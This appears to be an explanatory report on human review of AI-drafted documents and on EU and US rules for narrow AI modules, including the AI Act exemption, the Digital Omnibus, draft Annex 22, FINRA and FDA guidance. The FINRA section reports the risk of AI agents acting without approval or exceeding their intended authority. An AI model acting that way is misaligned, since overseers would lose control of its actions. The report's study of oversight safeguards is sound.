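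The reviewers checked tables rather than AI-written text, and had much less time than a real submission would allow. Drug companies also have a second programmer produce important results independently. The 47% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors would reach a regulator. Many of the missed errors required a calculation or a comparison between tables, which code does better. A firm should have code do these checks first so that reviewers can focus on conclusions and omissions.

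Reviewers may also trust AI output too much, a tendency called automation bias. Baser summarises two experiments that measured this in medical diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients, some with advice from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with the biased advice. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce the drop. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when they saw an incorrect AI suggestion.

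The effect may be smaller for documents, because people who edit a report over several days can open the sources and ask colleagues. But the experiments are a strong reason not to assume that an expert who approves a document has noticed its errors. The effect of the explanations is especially relevant because drafting systems often show their reasoning as a safeguard. Co-Investigator AI, for example, shows investigators its reasoning and confidence scores.

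Evidence on whether reviewing a draft saves time is mixed. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025, in which 17 physicians completed documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each discharge summary an average of 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on referral letters. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small study of orthopaedic notes, reports that editing took 55 seconds and writing took 81. Neither result applies directly to a study report of up to 300 pages, where checking a single claim may require reading several tables.

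### Making human review a stronger gate

Source links make it easier to check what a draft contains. A reviewer can click on "65.0%", see row 1 and confirm the figure in a few seconds. But links lead from the draft to the source, so they cannot reveal a finding that the draft omits. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list the main findings from the tables before reading the draft, then look for each one in it. This may also reduce automation bias, because the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's output. Both benefits are plausible, but the evaluations of PROVE, AutoIND and Co-Investigator AI did not test them.

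A second language model is a cheaper reviewer than a person but may be too lenient. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet and a person scored three AI-written research reports against the same 28-item checklist. The model's scores averaged 96% and the person's 82%. For example, the model accepted a promise to supply the code on request, while the person wanted it in a public repository. Three reports are too few for a general estimate, but the difference suggests that a model is better used to raise extra warnings than to excuse a draft from human review.

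Independently rechecking a random sample of accepted reports can reveal errors the first reviewer missed. Suppose 3% of the reports that investigators accept contain a serious error, and a second person rechecks 100 of them at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty report is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. If the second person recognises only 47% of faulty reports, the chance of finding at least one falls to $1 - (1 - 0.03 \times 0.47)^{100}$, or about 76%. The second person should start from the case data without seeing the first reviewer's notes, because otherwise both are likely to miss the same errors.

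A firm can also directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts and removing any that remain before filing. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from 60% to 86%. The planted errors should include omissions and misleading conclusions as well as wrong numbers, since reviewers may be much better at finding some kinds than others.

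Published studies rarely provide this information. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, note that research on AI-written medical reports covers safety and human oversight sparsely and inconsistently. For health-economics submissions, Baser proposes that companies state how much of the AI's output people reviewed, who the reviewers were, what qualifications they had and how often they disagreed with the output. Like Lloyds' figures on fraud recommendations, a disagreement rate is hard to interpret alone. Also reporting the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught would help show whether a low disagreement rate reflects good drafts or inattentive reviewers.

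## What EU and US rules say about narrow tasks and agent scope

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies AI systems with certain sensitive uses, such as judging whether a person can repay a loan, as high-risk and requires them to meet extra requirements. A system that performs only a "narrow procedural task" can be exempt. But the exemption depends on how the system affects decisions about people, so having a single function is not enough to qualify. A module that only scores loan applicants, for example, is still high-risk.

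The Act is binding, but the Commission's guidelines on the exemption are a draft and won't be binding even when final. Most of what US regulators have published on agents and on models for drug applications is also guidance.

### Many workflows need no exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The essential services include lending to individuals and life and health insurance.

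According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive. Several workflows described earlier therefore appear to fall outside it:

- The burst-pipe claim concerns home insurance, and the insurance entry covers only life and health.
- The agent that verifies business customers assesses companies. Checks against money laundering are also outside the lending entry unless the system judges a person's creditworthiness as well.
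- A bank that drafts suspicious-activity reports is meeting its own legal duty. The Commission does not regard a firm in that position as acting on behalf of the police, so the law-enforcement entries don't apply.
- Annex III has no entry for clinical study reports.

The exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act matters only for systems with a listed use, such as consumer credit. Developers of other systems gain nothing under it by narrowing what a module may do, though other laws still apply to those systems. The Commission excludes some consumer loans, such as those for travel, from the listed use because it doesn't consider them essential.

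### The conditions for the exemption

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, begins with a general test. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task.
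- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- (c) It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

Under Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The recital's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files.

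A provider that meets one condition doesn't have to prove separately that its system is free of risk. But the European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the material-influence test. It uses visa applications to show the difference between sorting and judging. A system may convert documents to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests what the official should do next.

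The same distinction applies to individual fields in an input/output contract. An `employer` field copies a fact from a payslip, while an `income_reliable` field requires the model to judge the applicant. A developer could easily add the second field and turn a procedural module into one that evaluates people.

A preparatory task has to come before the assessment and provide only general input. For example, a system may show an official the legal provisions that apply to benefit claims. If it recommends what to do with a particular claim, the Commission no longer considers its task preparatory.

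A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption under any of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve a prediction or judgement. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines, notes that many systems that assess creditworthiness will involve profiling.

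### Three modules in one loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank in the EU for a €20,000 home-renovation loan. One module extracts figures from her payslips and bank statements, another calculates a credit score, and a third drafts the letter telling her the result.

| Module | Considered alone | In a workflow that decides automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts income and debts | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Probably high-risk, because its output feeds the score |
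| Scores the applicant | High-risk | High-risk |
| Drafts the letter | Probably exempt, or outside the listed use | Disputable, but a good case for exemption if the decision is already fixed |

The extraction module does exactly what recital 53 describes, since it turns documents into structured data. But it can still influence the outcome, even though it doesn't assess the applicant. If her payslip gives a monthly income of €2,400 and the module returns €4,200, her existing loan payments of €600 seem to take up 14% of her income instead of 25%, and the scoring module gives her a better score than she should have.

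The Commission assesses the whole system in such cases. A procedural or preparatory function stays eligible for the exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and its outputs don't materially influence an individual case. On this reading, the extraction module would lose the exemption. Few uses of the recital's own example, structuring data, would qualify either, because organisations usually structure data to base something on it.

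The Commission is more generous elsewhere in the same draft, where it exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, and a chatbot that answers the official's questions about facts such as the applicant's age. In both cases, the official has to review the relevant information before deciding. A bank would therefore have a better case for the exemption if a loan officer read the payslips alongside the extracted figures than if the figures went straight into a score.

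This distinction depends on the officer checking the documents, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this will happen. The Commission also warns that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human to the process. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory.

**Scoring.** The Act lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, whether the score is a number, a ranking or a label. Because the module evaluates the applicant's economic situation from her personal data, it also profiles her, which rules out the exemption. The module is high-risk even though a loan officer makes the final decision and the module has no access to the payment system. The credit agent in Fournier and Limonad's loan process is instructed not to approve or reject anyone, but that would not change its classification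 either.

The Act excludes fraud detection from the lending entry based on its purpose, regardless of how much influence the system has. A system whose main purpose is to find forged payslips or identity documents is outside the entry, and according to the Commission it stays outside even if the bank later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A module that flags a payslip as forged, which can lead the bank to reject an application, may therefore face lighter rules than one that copies the income from it.

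If a loan officer has already made the decision and the letter module receives it as a fixed field, the module doesn't affect the substance of the decision. The Commission places a comparable tool, which handles complaints after a credit decision, outside the listed use as long as it doesn't reassess the applicant.

Condition (b) requires a completed human activity whose result the AI then improves. Rewriting the officer's own letter in plainer language would qualify, but writing a new letter after an automated refusal probably wouldn't. The bank would do better to argue that the module's task is procedural, though that argument fails if the module also chooses the reasons for the refusal or decides whether to offer a smaller loan.

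### Splitting a system into parts

The Commission's draft is meant to stop a lender from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting one credit system into ten modules and claiming the exemption for nine of them. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. This explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. The law firm Freshfields describes the remaining exemption as a "limited carve-out" for components that are separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

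This approach fits the roof claim, in which no single module produced the refusal. It also means a module's classification can change with the workflow around it. A bank could use the same extraction module to file incoming post and to prepare credit decisions, but only the second use would bring it under the high-risk rules.

A bank has some room to disagree with the draft guidelines. Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system" and doesn't explain how to count the parts of a workflow, so the rule on split systems is the European Commission's interpretation. The Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, will probably follow the guidelines until the court rules, so a bank that relied on a more lenient reading would be taking a risk.

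A company that buys a module from a vendor can still take on the provider's obligations under Article 25 of the EU AI Act if it changes the module's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank might do this by making a vendor's general document-reading tool part of its credit assessment. The rule also applies to general-purpose AI systems. A vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding credit decisions in its terms of service if its advertising presents the tool as suitable for them.

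### Claiming the exemption

No authority has to approve an exemption in advance. The provider assesses its own system, and before putting it on the market or into service, it has to document:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system would otherwise be high-risk;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile people.

The provider then registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

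Step records would help a bank defend its assessment, because they show which fields each module returned and where those values went. But if the records show that the loan officer approved every application within seconds, the bank would struggle to argue that the officer reviewed the payslips.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is binding and postponed the main high-risk rules:

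| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed part includes the classification rules in Article 6, so the exemption starts to apply on the same day as the duties it removes.

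The Omnibus kept registration for exempt systems but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. They still have to name the condition they rely on and keep the full assessment for the authorities. The change saves providers little work, since they have to write the assessment anyway, but it leaves applicants and journalists with less information about why a lender's system is exempt.

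The EU's Omnibus gives existing systems a grace period. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the bank significantly changes the design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that replaces the language model inside one module would have to judge whether that is a significant change. Many banks will face this question because providers regularly retire old models.

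The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline, as Secure Privacy's vendor guide *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* notes. The Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, also calls them a draft. The final version could still change the treatment of split systems, the part of the text that matters most to single-function modules.

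### Language models in medicines manufacturing

The EU's draft rules for medicines manufacturing are much stricter about language models. Medicine manufacturers in the EU must follow quality standards called good manufacturing practice. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to these standards that covers artificial intelligence. The consultation text was not binding and its wording may have changed, so manufacturers should check any later version.

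The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only deterministic models that are static, meaning they don't keep learning while in use. A frozen image classifier that checks tablets for cracks could meet both requirements.

The draft separately states that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. This would exclude a language-model module from those applications even if it were part of a fixed workflow with gates, and even if the model ran at its least random setting and its output never varied.

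A manufacturer could still use a language model to write ordinary code in advance, as XY-Corp does, and then run that code in the critical step without a model. The company would have to validate the code like any other software in its plant. This is an inference from the draft's wording, and an inspector might ask how the company had checked code that a model wrote.

The draft permits language models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. A module that drafts training material for factory staff might qualify, but one that summarises a report on a contaminated batch might not, since staff could use the summary to decide whether to release the medicine.

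Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some narrow modules, whatever technology they use, because they have little effect on a decision. By contrast, draft Annex 22 rules out a whole type of model wherever a mistake could reach a patient, even if the module's task is small.

### FINRA on agents that exceed their scope

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by the government, regulates its member brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, discusses AI agents as an emerging risk. This guidance creates no new legal duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping bind its members whatever technology they use.

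FINRA warns that an agent may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority its user intended. It also warns that tasks with many reasoning steps can be hard to trace, which makes an agent's behaviour difficult to audit. General-purpose agents may lack the knowledge needed for specialised financial work.

It suggests that firms consider monitoring which systems and data an agent can access, deciding where a person must be involved, tracking the agent's actions and decisions, and setting guardrails that restrict its behaviour. A workflow of single-function modules can do all of this with its tool lists, gates and step records.

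A brokerage could also follow FINRA's suggestions with a more flexible agent, such as the one in Guda and colleagues' planning design. FINRA is concerned about agents exceeding their authority, and a firm can set and enforce limits on that authority without restricting the agent to one job.

### The FDA's context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, ties the evidence for a model to the particular job the model does. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft was not binding, and a later version may differ.

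The company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. Next it assesses the risk, based on how much the model's output influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. It plans its tests in proportion to that risk, carries them out, documents the results and judges whether the model is good enough for that use.

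The guidance gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If the model alone decides, its influence is high and so are the consequences of a mistake, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. If doctors also used a reliable laboratory test to decide, the model would have less influence and the company could justify testing it less extensively.

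Narrow scope helps here by giving the company a well-defined claim to test. A module that returns one risk category from ten stated inputs has a clear context of use, while an agent that chooses which records to consult might do a somewhat different job for each patient. But validation doesn't automatically carry over to a new use. If the company tested the module only on adults and later used it for children, it would have to redefine the context of use and reassess the risk.

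The FDA's idea of influence resembles the EU's test of material influence, but the FDA treats influence as a matter of degree. The extraction module in the loan example is either exempt under Article 6(3) or not, whereas a similar module in a clinical trial would need more evidence under the FDA's approach as its output became more important to the result. The FDA's approach better reflects how extraction errors cause harm.

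The draft guidance excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, including AI that drafts regulatory submissions, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Systems such as NovoScribe and AutoIND might therefore fall outside the guidance. The exclusion is reasonable for a tool that corrects grammar but harder to defend for one that could leave five liver injuries out of a safety summary, and a company could not safely assume that the exclusion covers such a tool.

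### What each rule requires

| Text | Status | Effect on narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) of the AI Act | Binding law, applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Rewards narrow tasks that don't materially influence a decision about a person |
| European Commission's guidelines on Article 6 | Draft published in May 2026, not binding | Remove most of that reward when the modules jointly influence a decision |
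| Annex 22 | Consultation draft of July 2025 | Would keep language models out of critical uses, however narrow their task |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance, creates no new duties | Suggests limits on access and behaviour, with records and human oversight |
| FDA's guidance on AI for drug decisions | Draft of January 2025, not binding | Requires a defined role and makes the evidence easier to provide when the role is small |

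None of these texts requires a firm to divide its work into single-function modules. Annex 22 and the FDA's guidance come closest, because a company has to define what its model is for before validating it. The AI Act requires measures such as risk management, automatic logs and human oversight for systems that remain high-risk, but a firm could provide all of them for an agent with a broad task.

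The binding exemption in Article 6(3) would save a lender a lot of compliance work if it covered the credit workflow, but the modules that make the workflow useful are unlikely to qualify because they influence the decision. This is consistent with the survey by Pan and colleagues, in which few respondents ranked compliance as their first priority. Narrower modules give a lender better protection against errors and misuse, but the lender should still budget for the full high-risk duties from December 2027.
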